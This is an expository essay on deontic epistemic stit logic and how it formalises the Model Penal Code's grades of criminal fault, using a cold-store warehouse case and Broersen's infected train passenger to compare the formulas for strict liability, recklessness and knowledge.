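# Logics of obligation, agency and knowledge for telling knowing, reckless and negligent conduct apart

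## Grades of fault, and the logic of choice, knowledge and obligation

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into a forbidden act, the *actus reus*, and the state of mind that the law requires alongside it, the *mens rea*. The state of mind comes in grades, so courts treat a hunter who deliberately kills a rival differently from one who kills a rival he mistook for a deer. A small group of logicians and computer scientists has tried to write these grades as formulas, precise enough for anyone to check whether a given situation satisfies them. Their logic, called deontic epistemic stit logic, has operators for what an agent ought to do ("deontic"), what it knows ("epistemic") and what it brings about ("stit", short for "sees to it that").

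### One harm, several storekeepers

Suppose a food warehouse has a cold store with a door that locks from the outside. At closing time a cleaner is still inside, behind the last row of shelves. The storekeeper locks up and goes home, and by morning the cleaner has lost two fingers to frostbite. A night guard could have prevented the injury, but skips the round on most nights and skipped it on this one.

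In four versions of this case, only the storekeeper's state of mind differs. Paul has a grudge, saw the cleaner go in, and turns the key to hurt him. Kim also saw the cleaner go in. She has nothing against him, but her bus leaves in four minutes, and she turns the key knowing that the guard seldom walks the corridor. Rosa saw nobody. She knows that the cleaner is often still inside at this hour and thinks of this before turning the key, but she does not look. Neil never thinks of the cleaner, although the mop bucket is standing next to the door.

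In the United States the usual names for these four come from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The Institute adopted the text in 1962 as a model for legislatures, and thirty-four states passed criminal codes between 1962 and 1983 that drew on it to some degree. The New Hampshire General Court's statute, *General Requirements of Culpability*, has the same four grades. Section 2.02 of the Code defines them. Paul acts *purposely*, because the injury is his "conscious object". Kim acts *knowingly*. Knowing a circumstance, such as somebody being in the room, means being aware of it; knowing a result, such as frostbite, means being aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. Rosa acts *recklessly*, because she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Neil acts *negligently*, because he should be aware of such a risk and is not. The lapse must also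 be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would have behaved, in Rosa's case, or from the care a reasonable person would have taken, in Neil's. The risk can be equally large in both cases, but only Rosa is aware of it.

Two further clauses of the *Model Penal Code* bear on any formalisation. Under section 2.02(5), a higher grade of fault satisfies a lower one, so proof that Paul acted purposely is enough for an offence that requires only negligence. Under section 2.02(7), legal knowledge is weaker than certainty, because a person counts as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability of it, unless she actually believes that it is not so.

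Strict liability, which the Code calls absolute liability, ranks below negligence. A fifth storekeeper, Stella, walked the aisles and called out twice before locking up, but got no answer because the cleaner had fallen asleep behind a pallet. She is not at fault in any ordinary sense, but a safety regulation could still penalise her for locking a door with a person behind it, whatever she knew. The Code's drafters tolerated this only for offences that carry nothing worse than a fine.

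Jan Broersen's *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (2009) orders the grades of fault by the excuses each one allows. "I did not have bad intentions" is a good defence to an offence of purpose but not to one of knowledge, where "I did not know what I was doing" still works. Having been unsure is no defence to an offence of recklessness, and not having realised is no defence to one of negligence. Under strict liability, no excuse about one's state of mind works. Broersen left purpose out of his logic because the logic has no operator for goals. Philosophers still disagree about whether negligence should count as fault at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* surveys the view that all blame traces back to some act done in the awareness that it was wrong.

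### Choice as a way of cutting down the future

Philosophers worked out the logic of agency long before anyone applied it to *mens rea*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action*, Brian Chellas gave the first clearly semantic account in 1969. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu then developed stit theory in a series of papers and a 2001 book, building on Arthur Prior and Richmond Thomason's account of branching time. Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) turned stit into a theory of what agents ought to do, and Herzig and Troquard's *Knowing How to Play* (2006) added knowledge. Broersen's mens rea paper combined action, knowledge and obligation. The definitions here follow *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021).

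This picture represents the world as a tree whose nodes are *moments*. A *history* is one complete course of events, running through the tree from bottom to top. Histories branch only towards the future, so each moment has a fixed past but may have an open future. Since what will happen depends on which history turns out to be the real one, a sentence about the future has a truth value only at a pair of a moment and a history through it. Logicians call this pair an *index* and write it m/h.

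The warehouse case forms a tree. At an early moment m₀ the cleaner either goes into the cold store or goes home. If he goes in, closing time is moment m₁ and he is inside. If he goes home, closing time is moment m₂ and the room is empty. At both m₁ and m₂ the storekeeper, agent *a*, can lock the door or leave it open. At m₁ the guard, agent *b*, can also make the round or skip it, which gives four histories. At m₂ the guard makes no difference, so two histories are enough. Let p stand for "the cleaner gets stuck behind the locked door tonight" and q for "the cleaner gets frostbite tonight".

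| Index | Storekeeper | Guard | p (stuck) | q (frostbite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁/h₁ | locks | skips the round | true | true |
| m₁/h₂ | locks | makes the round | true | false |
| m₁/h₃ | leaves open | skips the round | false | false |
| m₁/h₄ | leaves open | makes the round | false | false |
| m₂/h₅ | locks | – | false | false |
| m₂/h₆ | leaves open | – | false | false |

Stit theory treats an action as just the set of histories it leaves possible. Locking the door at m₁ is the set {h₁, h₂}, and leaving it open is {h₃, h₄}. Each such set is a *choice cell*. An agent's cells at a moment divide up all the histories through that moment without overlap, so the actual history lies in exactly one cell, the one the agent selects. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, describe this as representing agency by the state of affairs an agent secures, not by the action it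 performs to secure it. A bare stit model therefore doesn't record how the agent secures that state of affairs, for example by turning a key.

The cells must satisfy two constraints. First, an agent cannot choose now between histories that divide only later. At m₀ nobody can pick h₁ over h₃, because the two stay together until m₁. Second, *independence of agents* requires any choice open to one agent to be compatible with any choice open to the others at the same moment. At m₁ the storekeeper has two cells, the guard has {h₁, h₃} for skipping and {h₂, h₄} for the round, and each of the storekeeper's cells shares a history with each of the guard's. If locking the door made the round impossible, this would not be a legitimate model of two agents choosing at once.

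With the tree in place the operators have short definitions:

- □φ is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m. Then φ is *settled*, and nobody can change it any more. Its counterpart ◇φ is true when φ holds on at least one history through m.
- [a]φ is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the cell that agent *a* selects at m/h. The agent sees to it that φ, whatever anybody else does.

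At m₁/h₁ the storekeeper sees to it that the cleaner gets stuck, so [a]p is true, since p holds on both h₁ and h₂. This outcome was not settled, since the door stays open on h₃. ◇[a]¬p is also true, since the storekeeper could have acted to ensure that the cleaner did not get stuck.

At m₁/h₁ the cleaner gets frostbite, but the storekeeper does not see to it. [a]q is false because locking the door leaves h₂ open, and on h₂ the guard arrives in time. The guard does not see to it either, because skipping the round leaves h₃ open, where the door is unlocked and nothing happens. Only the two together see to it that the cleaner gets frostbite, because their joint choice narrows the future to h₁. A lawyer would find this odd, since the basic test of causation in section 2.03 of the Code is whether the result would have happened but for the conduct, and with the guard asleep, locking the door meets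 that test. The stit operator is stricter because it requires the choice to guarantee the result. The formalism can still represent the storekeeper's omission: [a]¬q is false at m₁/h₁ while ◇[a]¬q is true, which means the storekeeper had an action that made frostbite impossible and did not take it. Formulas of duty can apply to that omission.

As defined, the stit operator also counts too much as an agent's doing. If φ is settled, it holds on all histories through the moment, including all those in the agent's cell, so every agent automatically sees to it that φ. At m₁ the storekeeper therefore "sees to it" that the cold store is cold. Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* (1995) excludes these cases by also requiring that φ be false on some other history through the moment, which gives [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ. The storekeeper then deliberatively sees to it that p, but not that the room is cold.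 Broersen used the extra condition to capture part of what criminal law means by a voluntary act, namely that the person could have done otherwise. In his example, a man thrown from a tall building survives by landing on a passer-by and killing him. The falling man may know that he is about to hit someone, but there is no *actus reus* because he has no choice.

Broersen also made the effects of an action appear at the next moment, whereas the classical theory evaluates them at the moment of action. He gave a philosophical reason, that acting takes time, and a practical one, that the classical logic with operators for groups of agents is undecidable. This means no algorithm can determine for every formula of that logic whether it is valid.

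### Knowledge, and what it has to range over

To represent what an agent knows, one adds a relation linking the indices it cannot tell apart. The indices it cannot tell apart from the actual one form its *information set*, and Kₐφ is true when φ holds at every index in that set. If the relation is an equivalence relation, as nearly all of this literature assumes, knowledge obeys the S5 principles. What an agent knows is true (Kₐφ → φ). If it knows something, it knows that it knows it (Kₐφ → KₐKₐφ). If it does not know something, it knows that it does not know it (¬Kₐφ → Kₐ¬Kₐφ).

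At m₁/h₁, Kim has seen the cleaner and is locking the door. She cannot tell whether the guard will come, so her information set is {m₁/h₁, m₁/h₂}. At both indices [a]p is true, so Kₐ[a]p, the standard formula for *knowingly doing* something, is also true. Kim knowingly shuts the cleaner in. Rosa does not know whether anyone is inside, so her set is {m₁/h₁, m₁/h₂, m₂/h₅}. At m₂/h₅ she locks an empty room, so p is false there and Kₐ[a]p fails. She sees to it that the cleaner gets stuck, but does so unknowingly. Broersen gave an everyday example of this, remarking that anyone who sends an email brings about far more than they are aware of.

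Both sets satisfy the *own-action condition*, under which an agent cannot tell apart the histories within the cell it selects. The agent therefore knows no more about the future than its own action settles. Broersen showed that this condition amounts to nobody knowing what others are choosing at the same time. He also imposed a *uniformity condition*, which requires that situations an agent cannot tell apart offer it matching actions. At both m₁ and m₂, Rosa can lock the door or leave it open. If the door had no lock at m₂, checking the door would tell her which moment she was at.

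The information sets contain indices, which are moments paired with histories. In much of computer science, the agent is instead uncertain between states of the world, which here means between moments. If Kim's uncertainty were of that kind, she could tell m₁ from m₂ but could not tell apart any two indices at m₁. Her information set would then contain all four, including those on h₃ and h₄, where she leaves the door open, so Kₐ[a]p would be false even as she turned the key. In general, when uncertainty is between moments, whatever an agent knows it also knows to be settled. So if it knows that [a]p, then [a]p is settled, and therefore p is settled, which deliberate action rules out. No agent could knowingly do anything that it might have left undone, and no conduct would fall under the law's grade of knowledge. Duijf and colleagues rejected moment-based uncertainty for this reason.

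Horty and Pacuit had accepted it and solved the problem another way. They gave actions types, so that "lock" at m₁ and "lock" at m₂ are two cells of one type. An agent then knowingly brings about φ if the type of action it performs guarantees φ at every moment it cannot rule out. The two solutions agree. Duijf and colleagues proved that one can turn any model with action types into one without them by counting two indices as indistinguishable only if they were so before and the agent performs the same type of action at both. In Rosa's case, uncertainty between moments gives her a set of all six indices, and keeping only those at which she locks leaves {m₁/h₁, m₁/h₂, m₂/h₅}, the same set as above.

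Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, use terms from game theory to distinguish what an agent knows regardless of its choice (*ex ante*), what it knows once it has chosen but before it learns what the others chose (*ex interim*), and what it knows once all the choices are known (*ex post*). Kim's knowledge that she is shutting the cleaner in is *ex interim*. She learns *ex post* that he has lost two fingers because she shut him in, and no grade of fault in section 2.02 depends on that knowledge.

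This formalization does not match the Code closely in borderline cases. Kim is practically certain of frostbite, which is enough for knowledge under section 2.02, yet Kₐ[a]q is false for her because the guard turns up on one unlikely history. If she had merely thought it very likely that the cleaner was inside, section 2.02(7) would still count her as knowing he was there, but the operator would not. One index in the information set is enough to defeat knowledge or to make something a possibility for the agent, so the operator does not measure whether a risk is "substantial". It also does not represent whether a risk is "unjustifiable".

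The problem is worse at the lower grades of fault. Neil wrongly assumes that the room is empty. Knowledge in S5 is always true, so he cannot know this, and his information set has to contain the actual index m₁/h₁. It also contains m₂/h₅, since nothing he noticed rules out an empty room. Rosa has the same set, and so does Stella, who searched and was unlucky. The third S5 principle also implies that Neil knows that he does not know whether he is shutting someone in, which is exactly the awareness that a negligent person lacks. Paul's set is the same as Kim's, so the five storekeepers, four at different grades of fault and one without fault, have only two information sets between them. Whatever separates Rosa from Neil and Stella has to come from outside the knowledge operator, for instance from beliefs that can be false or from a standard of what a careful person would have found out.

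### Two ways to say "ought"

One way of adding obligation goes back to Alan Ross Anderson, and Paul Bartha brought it into stit theory. It uses a special proposition V, the *violation constant*, which is true wherever the rules have been violated. An agent ought to see to it that φ if, at the present moment, every action available to it that does not ensure φ ensures V. In the warehouse, h₁ and h₂ are marked with V because the rules forbid locking anyone in. At m₁ locking the door ensures V and leaving it open does not, so the storekeeper ought to see to it that the cleaner does not get stuck. Broersen preferred this method partly because V is just another atomic proposition, so the axioms he had already proved complete for action and knowledge stay complete when he adds obligation. The grades of fault then come from varying what must be true of the agent's knowledge before V follows. Because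 V is either true or false, a model with only one such constant cannot rank a ruined finger as worse than a ruined crate of lettuce.

The alternative starts from such a ranking. In *Agency and obligation*, Horty (1996) borrowed from decision theory the idea of ordering actions by the value of the histories they leave open. An agent ought to bring about whatever all its best actions bring about. Suppose the stock spoils if the door stays open overnight, and getting stuck is bad for the cleaner even when the guard frees him. Then leaving the door open is better at m₁ whatever the guard does, locking is better at m₂, and the storekeeper's duty changes between two moments that Rosa cannot tell apart. Suppose instead that the guard would free the cleaner within minutes, unhurt and with the stock saved. Then h₂, on which the storekeeper locks the door, is the best history, so it would be best that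 the storekeeper locks the door. But it does not follow that the storekeeper ought to lock it, because the ranking compares whole actions, and the same action leads to h₁ if the guard is asleep. This gap between what ought to be and what an agent ought to do is the main theme of Horty's 2001 book. As van Berkel and Lyon (2021) point out in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, the ranking approach implies that if an agent ought to see to something, some action open to the agent must ensure it. The approach does not exclude empty duties, such as a duty at m₂ to keep the cleaner from getting stuck in a room he has already left. Van Berkel and Lyon replaced the values with a more abstract relation between indices, so that they could adopt or drop such principles one at a time.

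### Formulas about a single run

Engineers who check software often use a more limited kind of logic. Linear temporal logic has operators for "at the next moment", "until", "at some point in the future" and "always from now on", and the truth of each at m/h depends only on what happens along h. A logic built solely from such operators is a *trace logic*, whose formulas are true or false of one run of a system taken alone. "If the door is ever locked with someone inside, someone unlocks it within the hour" is a trace formula, and h₁ violates it. By contrast, the truth of formulas with □, [a] and Kₐ at m₁/h₁ depends on h₂, h₃ and, for Rosa, an evening when the cleaner went home. Paul, Kim, Rosa, Neil and Stella all produced the same run of events in the warehouse, so no trace formula about those events can distinguish their cases. A fuller log might record what each of them saw, but a record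 of h₁ would not include the open door on h₃, which never happened.

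## The infected train passenger: Broersen's formulas for strict, reckless and knowing violations

The storekeepers in the warehouse all turned the same key. Broersen tells such people apart by keeping the act fixed and varying the obligation. His mens rea paper contains five obligations not to cause the same harm. Each has its own *trigger*, the condition under which an action counts as a breach, and three of the five triggers refer to what the agent knows. Because the triggers are formulas, we can prove which obligations imply which others. The resulting order differs from the lawyers' ranking of the grades of fault and from the ranking in Broersen's own introduction.

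Broersen circulated a draft of the paper in May 2009 and revised it in March 2010. The *Journal of Applied Logic* published it in June 2011. In the revision, he kept the five triggers but corrected the logic of action underlying them and reversed his reading of the formulas about ignorance of the law.

### Effects at the next moment

In Broersen's logic, [a]φ (which he writes [a xstit]φ) is true at m/h when φ holds at the *next* moment on every history in the cell that agent *a* selects. Time therefore runs in steps. The operator X stands for a single step, so Xφ is true at m/h when φ is true at the moment that follows m on h.

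Suppose a passenger gets on a train. His choice cells are now sets of possible next moments. By sitting down beside somebody he rules out the next moments at which he sits alone, and the other travellers' simultaneous choices rule out more. Once everybody has chosen, only one next moment remains, although many histories still run through it because people will go on choosing. The axiom for this is [Ags]φ ↔ X□φ, where Ags is the group of all agents. Together, all agents ensure exactly what will be settled at the next moment. The axiom for the empty group is [∅]φ ↔ □Xφ, which means that the empty group ensures only what is already settled to hold at the next moment.

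Broersen gave three reasons for delaying effects: acting takes time, he hoped for a decidable logic, and delayed effects suit the examples. He gave the third reason in the revision and called it the main one. He found it hard to think of a scenario that needs an effect at the moment of choice, except perhaps the mental effects of choosing. Computer scientists also model computation as a sequence of steps from state to state.

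The 2009 draft had no separate operator X and defined "next" as whatever all agents together bring about, which was a serious mistake. With the draft's other axioms, this definition yields Xφ → X□φ, so anything true at the next moment is already settled at that moment. The passenger could choose a seat but could make no choices after that, and neither could anyone else. Broersen noticed this, wrote that the earlier logic was not the one he had intended, and gave X its own definition.

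The gain in decidability probably comes less from timing than Broersen suggested. In *Logics of Responsibility*, a doctoral thesis that Broersen supervised, Ramírez Abarca (2023) explains that the classical logic of groups is undecidable only when there are at least three agents and a group's choices are exactly the overlaps of its members' choices. If a group may have finer choices than those overlaps, the logic is decidable even with instantaneous effects. Broersen's models follow this looser rule, requiring only that a larger group is at least as effective as any smaller group within it. *Decidability of an Xstit Logic* (2014) proves decidability for a non-temporal part of a next-state logic by shrinking any model to a finite one that agrees with it on the formulas in question. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use the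 same technique, called filtration, to show that a logic with both discrete time and obligation is complete and decidable. They apply it to legal notions such as a duty that persists over time and a power, in the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's sense of an ability to change legal relations.

### What an agent knows when it acts

Broersen adds the S5 knowledge operator Kₐ and proposes three axioms to connect it with action.

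The axiom called *ignorance of concurrent choices* is KₐXφ → Kₐ[a]φ. If the passenger knows that something will hold at the next moment, then he knows that his own action ensures it. This is the own-action condition in the form of an axiom. The converse also holds, because whatever an action ensures does happen, so an agent knows that something will hold at the next moment exactly when it knowingly ensures it. The axiom is strong, since even a commuter who has watched his neighbour get off at the same station for ten years does not know that she will get up now. She is free to stay, so the model contains a history on which she stays. The axiom would be false for the deliberative stit operator, which excludes whatever was already settled. For example, the passenger knows that the train will still have wheels at the next moment, but he does not deliberately see to it.

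Under the axiom of *recall of effects*, Kₐ[a]φ → XKₐφ, an agent that knowingly brings something about knows at the next moment that it has happened. A passenger who knowingly infects somebody will therefore know afterwards that the person is infected. The axiom doesn't settle what a passenger who infects somebody unknowingly will know. Combined with the axiom about concurrent choices, it gives KₐXφ → XKₐφ, which logicians call perfect recall or no forgetting. Broersen did not believe that all real agents meet this condition and proposed it for idealised agents with good memories.

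Under the uniformity axiom, ◇Kₐ[a]φ → Kₐ◇[a]φ, an agent that could knowingly ensure φ knows that one of its available actions ensures φ. Denying this would be absurd, because an agent might then be able to ensure φ knowingly while thinking it possible that none of its actions ensures φ. The converse is not an axiom and should not be. Suppose the only two free seats are each beside another traveller, and an infected passenger knows that one of these travellers is immune but not which one. He knows that one of his choices will keep everybody healthy, but he cannot make that choice knowingly.

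In later work, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen impose only the no-forgetting condition at the outset, because they want room for agents who are uncertain even about the nature of their own actions. In their example, Luther, a member of a bomb squad, has to cut the red or the green wire on one of two linked bombs, and the right colour depends on whether a colleague has secured that bomb's detonator. The colleague has failed, Luther cuts the red wire, and his bomb goes off. In one version, he has heard nothing about the detonator and picks red because it is statistically more likely to be right. In the other, he is secretly working for the terrorists, has found out that the detonator is not secured, and picks red for that reason. He sees to it that the bomb goes off in both versions, but he does so knowingly only in the second.

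Broersen showed that his logic is complete, meaning that every formula true at all indices of all such models has a proof from the axioms. The axioms are all Sahlqvist formulas, modal formulas that each correspond to a first-order condition on models, and a standard theorem guarantees completeness for any set of them. The theorem gives models made of abstract points, so Broersen also had to construct histories and moments. He linked points along the "next" relation to form histories, then grouped points with the same possible futures into moments. For the grades of fault, completeness means that any claim of the form "this obligation implies that one" either has a proof or fails in some model, which can be as small as the train example.

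### Was infecting the neighbour a voluntary act?

Broersen introduced the passenger to test what counts as an *actus reus*. You board a train without knowing that you carry a deadly contagious disease, and you choose to sit next to somebody, who catches it and will die. You could have sat elsewhere, so you deliberatively saw to it that he was infected. Broersen still held that there is no *actus reus*, even if the law forbids spreading fatal diseases, because "you did not know what you were doing".

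He concluded that a voluntary act involves knowledge, both of what one is doing and of the alternative. Writing ψ for the result, he offered two definitions:

- Kₐ[a]ψ ∧ Kₐ¬□Xψ: the agent knowingly brings ψ about and knows that ψ was not settled.
- Kₐ[a]ψ ∧ ¬Kₐ□Xψ: the agent knowingly brings ψ about and does not know ψ to be settled.

The ignorant passenger meets neither definition, because he does not knowingly infect anybody. The definitions give different results for a passenger who knows that he is infectious but suspects that his neighbour may already have the disease. He cannot be sure that her infection was still avoidable, so his act counts as voluntary only under the definition with ¬Kₐ□Xψ. Under that definition, he voluntarily brought about her infection even if she had the disease before he sat down and no choice of his could have changed that.

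The verdict on the original passenger is open to doubt. The Model Penal Code's list of involuntary acts, which Broersen quotes, consists of reflexes and convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, conduct under hypnosis, and other movements that do not come from the person's own effort or determination. Sitting down on a train is none of these. Under the Code, whether an act is voluntary depends on the bodily movement, and knowledge of its results bears instead on the grade of fault.

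Building knowledge of the result into the forbidden act also causes a problem for strict liability, which still requires a forbidden act. If infecting somebody counted as an act only when the passenger knew of it, strict liability would require knowledge and be no stricter than liability for knowing violations. Broersen remarks that his definitions already touch on *mens rea*. For the obligations, he drops the extra conditions, noting that they could be restored, and works with plain [a]φ. A natural solution is to apply his definitions to sitting down, which the passenger does knowingly and could have avoided, and to treat the infection as its result.

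### Five triggers

Let φ stand for "nobody is infected", meaning that nobody catches the disease from this passenger. Every obligation in the paper has the form □(trigger → [a]V), which means that every action at the present moment that meets the trigger ensures a violation at the next moment. Because of the □, the obligation depends only on the moment, so the passenger is under it while he is still looking for a seat and cannot escape it by choosing one seat over another.

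| Obligation | Trigger | Meaning of the trigger | Broersen's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| O[a]φ | ¬[a]φ | the action leaves infection possible | strict liability |
| O′[a]φ | [a]¬φ | the action guarantees infection | strict liability, weaker form |
| OK[a]φ | ¬Kₐ[a]φ | the agent does not know that the action is safe | recklessness |
| OK′[a]φ | Kₐ¬[a]φ | the agent knows that the action leaves infection possible | between recklessness and knowledge |
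| OK″[a]φ | Kₐ[a]¬φ | the agent knows that the action guarantees infection | knowledge |

No trigger for strict liability involves knowledge. In Broersen's example, a pedestrian who crosses at a red light cannot excuse himself to a police officer by saying that he did not do it knowingly. O and O′ differ in how they treat what other people might do. Suppose the infected passenger sits down beside a woman who may or may not get up in time to escape infection. His action makes infection possible but does not guarantee it, so he breaches O but not O′. He breaches O even if she gets up and stays healthy. Broersen wanted this result, since nobody should escape an obligation because of what others did. But for offences that consist in a harm, strict liability usually requires the prosecution to show that the harm happened. O′ is too lenient, since the passenger does not breach it even if the woman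 stays and catches the disease, because she could have left.

Broersen puts negligence under the same two formulas. In his view, a negligent agent is liable whatever it knew, and the only difference from strict liability is that people can argue about what a normal person would have foreseen. The logic has no operator for this normal person. It also has no formula for purpose, which he took up in *Making a Start with the stit Logic Analysis of Intentional Action* (2011).

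The grade between recklessness and knowledge was a by-product of writing the formulas down, and Broersen took it as evidence that the law's classification could be finer. He read Kₐ¬[a]φ to mean that the agent knowingly omits to do something, even if it is unsure of the outcome.

To compute the triggers, take two possible facts, that the passenger is infected or that he is healthy, and two actions, sitting beside somebody and sitting apart. Suppose at first that an infected passenger is certain to infect whoever he sits beside. The passenger knows where he is sitting but not whether he is infected. When he sits beside somebody, his information set therefore contains two indices at which he does so, one where he is infected and one where he is healthy. In the last two rows of the table, the passenger knows that he is infected, and in the last row his neighbour may get up in time. "Yes" means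 that the action meets the trigger, so it is a breach if the obligation is in force.

| Passenger and seat | O: ¬[a]φ | O′: [a]¬φ | OK: ¬Kₐ[a]φ | OK′: Kₐ¬[a]φ | OK″: Kₐ[a]¬φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, infected, beside | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Unsure, healthy, beside | no | no | **yes** | no | no |
| Unsure, infected, apart | no | no | no | no | no |
| Unsure, healthy, apart | no | no | no | no | no |
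| Knows he is infected, beside | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Knows he is infected, beside someone who may get up | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

The unsure passenger does not meet the OK′ trigger in any row. He would know that his action leaves infection possible only if it did so at every index in his information set, but he is healthy at one of them.

### Which obligation implies which

Two principles are enough to order the triggers. Knowledge is true, so Kₐψ → ψ. An action also has at least one outcome, so it cannot ensure both φ and ¬φ, which gives [a]¬φ → ¬[a]φ. From these:

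- ¬[a]φ → ¬Kₐ[a]φ. If the action does not ensure φ, the agent cannot know that it does.
- [a]¬φ → ¬[a]φ, by the principle about outcomes.
- Kₐ¬[a]φ → ¬[a]φ, since knowledge is true.
- Kₐ[a]¬φ → [a]¬φ, for the same reason.
- Kₐ[a]¬φ → Kₐ¬[a]φ. The agent knows that the action ensures ¬φ, and what it knows includes the logical consequences.

Obligations run the opposite way to their triggers. Suppose that OK[a]φ is in force, so that □(¬Kₐ[a]φ → [a]V). Any action that meets ¬[a]φ also meets ¬Kₐ[a]φ, and so it ensures V. Hence □(¬[a]φ → [a]V), which is O[a]φ. The same argument works for each line of the list and gives

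OK ⇒ O ⇒ O′ ⇒ OK″ and O ⇒ OK′ ⇒ OK″.

None of these implications holds in reverse, and O′ and OK′ do not imply each other. The rows of the table provide the counterexamples, if we assume in each case that V holds nowhere after the moment in question. When the unsure passenger is healthy, no action meets the trigger of O, so O holds and nobody can breach it. Sitting beside somebody does meet the trigger of OK and brings no violation, so OK fails. O therefore does not imply OK. When the unsure passenger is infected, OK′ and OK″ hold while O and O′ fail. When a passenger who knows he is infected can sit beside someone who may get up, O′ and OK″ hold while O and OK′ fail.

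The strongest of the five obligations, then, is the one for recklessness, and strict liability comes below it.

### A healthy passenger in breach

The passenger in the bold row is healthy, so the person he sits down beside cannot catch anything from him, and he has violated no strict obligation. But he could not rule out that he was infected, so he did not know that sitting there was safe. If the reckless obligation is in force, he has violated it.

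Broersen's introduction ranks the grades of fault the other way. The fewer excuses a grade allows, the greater its "deontic strength", so strict liability is strongest and purpose weakest. On this view, an excuse can only remove liability from an agent who has done something forbidden, because the agent did not know or was not sure. Anyone liable for recklessness would then also be liable under a strict rule. His formula ¬Kₐ[a]φ does not fit this view, because it leaves out the forbidden result and keeps only the lack of certainty.

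Broersen could reply that he wanted the implication OK ⇒ O, which he does mention. In a puzzle from Lennart Åqvist, a guard ought to know that the building is on fire, and since nobody can know a falsehood, it seems to follow that the building ought to be on fire. Broersen observed that OK ⇒ O has the same form but is harmless, because his obligations apply only to actions. Someone who ought to knowingly keep the neighbour healthy also ought to keep her healthy. Read this way, OK is a duty to make sure. It suits a rule against boarding a train without a negative test. Under such a rule the healthy passenger is at fault, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend is at fault even if nobody is coming. This is a good defence of the formula but not of the ranking, which puts recklessness below strict liability even though a duty to make sure demands more than a duty to avoid the harm.

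Another reply would be to put the harm back into the trigger and require both that the action guarantees infection and that the agent did not know it to be safe: [a]¬φ ∧ ¬Kₐ[a]φ. The healthy passenger then commits no violation. But the conjunction is equivalent to [a]¬φ alone, because nobody who guarantees an infection can know that the action is safe, so the reckless obligation becomes the same as the weaker strict one. Requiring that the agent be aware of its own uncertainty doesn't help, since S5 already guarantees this. Nor does requiring that the agent consider it possible that it is infecting somebody, because an agent that does infect somebody always has that index in its information set, as Neil and Stella did in the warehouse.

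Taking OK′ as the formula for recklessness does restore the order. The chain O ⇒ OK′ ⇒ OK″ then runs from strict liability through recklessness to knowledge, as in the informal ranking. This choice also fits Broersen's explanation of recklessness, where the agent performs an action that it "knows does not exclude an unlawful outcome". The most direct reading of that phrase is Kₐ¬[a]φ. But OK′ covers risks that depend on what other people will do and leaves out risks that depend on facts the agent has not checked. It therefore misses the ordinary cases of recklessness, such as the passenger who suspects that he has a deadly disease and sits beside somebody anyway, or Rosa, who thought of the cleaner and did not look.

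Ramírez Abarca later wrote a formula for recklessness that does contain the harm. Let θ stand for "he sits beside somebody", and let Bₐ be an operator for beliefs that the agent holds with probability one and that, unlike knowledge, may be false. Besides believing that infecting people is prohibited, the agent must satisfy

[a]θ ∧ □([a]θ → ¬φ) ∧ Bₐ◇([a]θ → ¬φ).

In the formula for recklessness, the passenger sits beside somebody, sitting there leads to infection, and he believes that it possibly does. (The stit operator here is the classical one, with effects at the moment of choice.) The healthy passenger is not reckless, since the middle condition fails for him. But the belief clause is too easy to meet. A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so [a]θ → ¬φ holds on any history on which he sits apart. Anyone who believes that he could have sat apart therefore satisfies the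 clause, including an infected passenger who is certain that he is healthy and is arguably at most negligent. A better clause would require that he not rule out □([a]θ → ¬φ), meaning that he gives some probability to being infectious. Saying how much probability makes the risk substantial then requires numbers. *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic* (Broersen 2011) added subjective probabilities to the logic, primarily for beliefs about what other agents are choosing at the same time.

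### Not knowing the law

So far the passenger's ignorance has been about facts. He may also be ignorant of the rule, and there the old maxim is *ignorantia juris non excusat*: not knowing the law is no defence. For each of the three obligations that mention knowledge, Broersen defined a variant with the knowledge operator in front of the violation as well:

- KOK[a]φ is □(¬Kₐ[a]φ → Kₐ[a]V).
- KOK′[a]φ is □(Kₐ¬[a]φ → Kₐ[a]V).
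- KOK″[a]φ is □(Kₐ[a]¬φ → Kₐ[a]V).

In the 2009 draft he presented these as the way to incorporate the maxim. In the revision he correctly reversed that reading. Suppose a tourist who knows that he is infected sits beside somebody in a country that punishes this, without having heard of the law. His action ensures V, but he does not know that it does, because he cannot rule out indices at which the same events break no rule. OK″ is in force for him and he breaches it, whatever he knows about the law, but KOK″ is not in force for him. The plain obligations therefore already contain the maxim, whereas a legal system that punished only breaches of the KOK obligations would make ignorance of the law an excuse.

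Adding knowledge before the arrow, in the trigger, changes which actions count as a breach, while adding it after the arrow makes the formula harder to satisfy. Each KOK obligation therefore implies its plain counterpart and binds only people who know that they would be breaking a rule.

Broersen also considered a fourth combination, □(¬[a]φ → Kₐ[a]V), in which the agent need not know that it is failing to comply but does know that it is committing a violation. This formula follows from his own KOK[a]φ, though he dismissed it as absurd. Any action that meets ¬[a]φ also meets ¬Kₐ[a]φ, and KOK then gives Kₐ[a]V. For example, the unsure passenger does not know whether he is infecting his neighbour, but if the rule forbids sitting beside people without being sure of not infecting them, and he knows the rule, then he knows he is breaking it.

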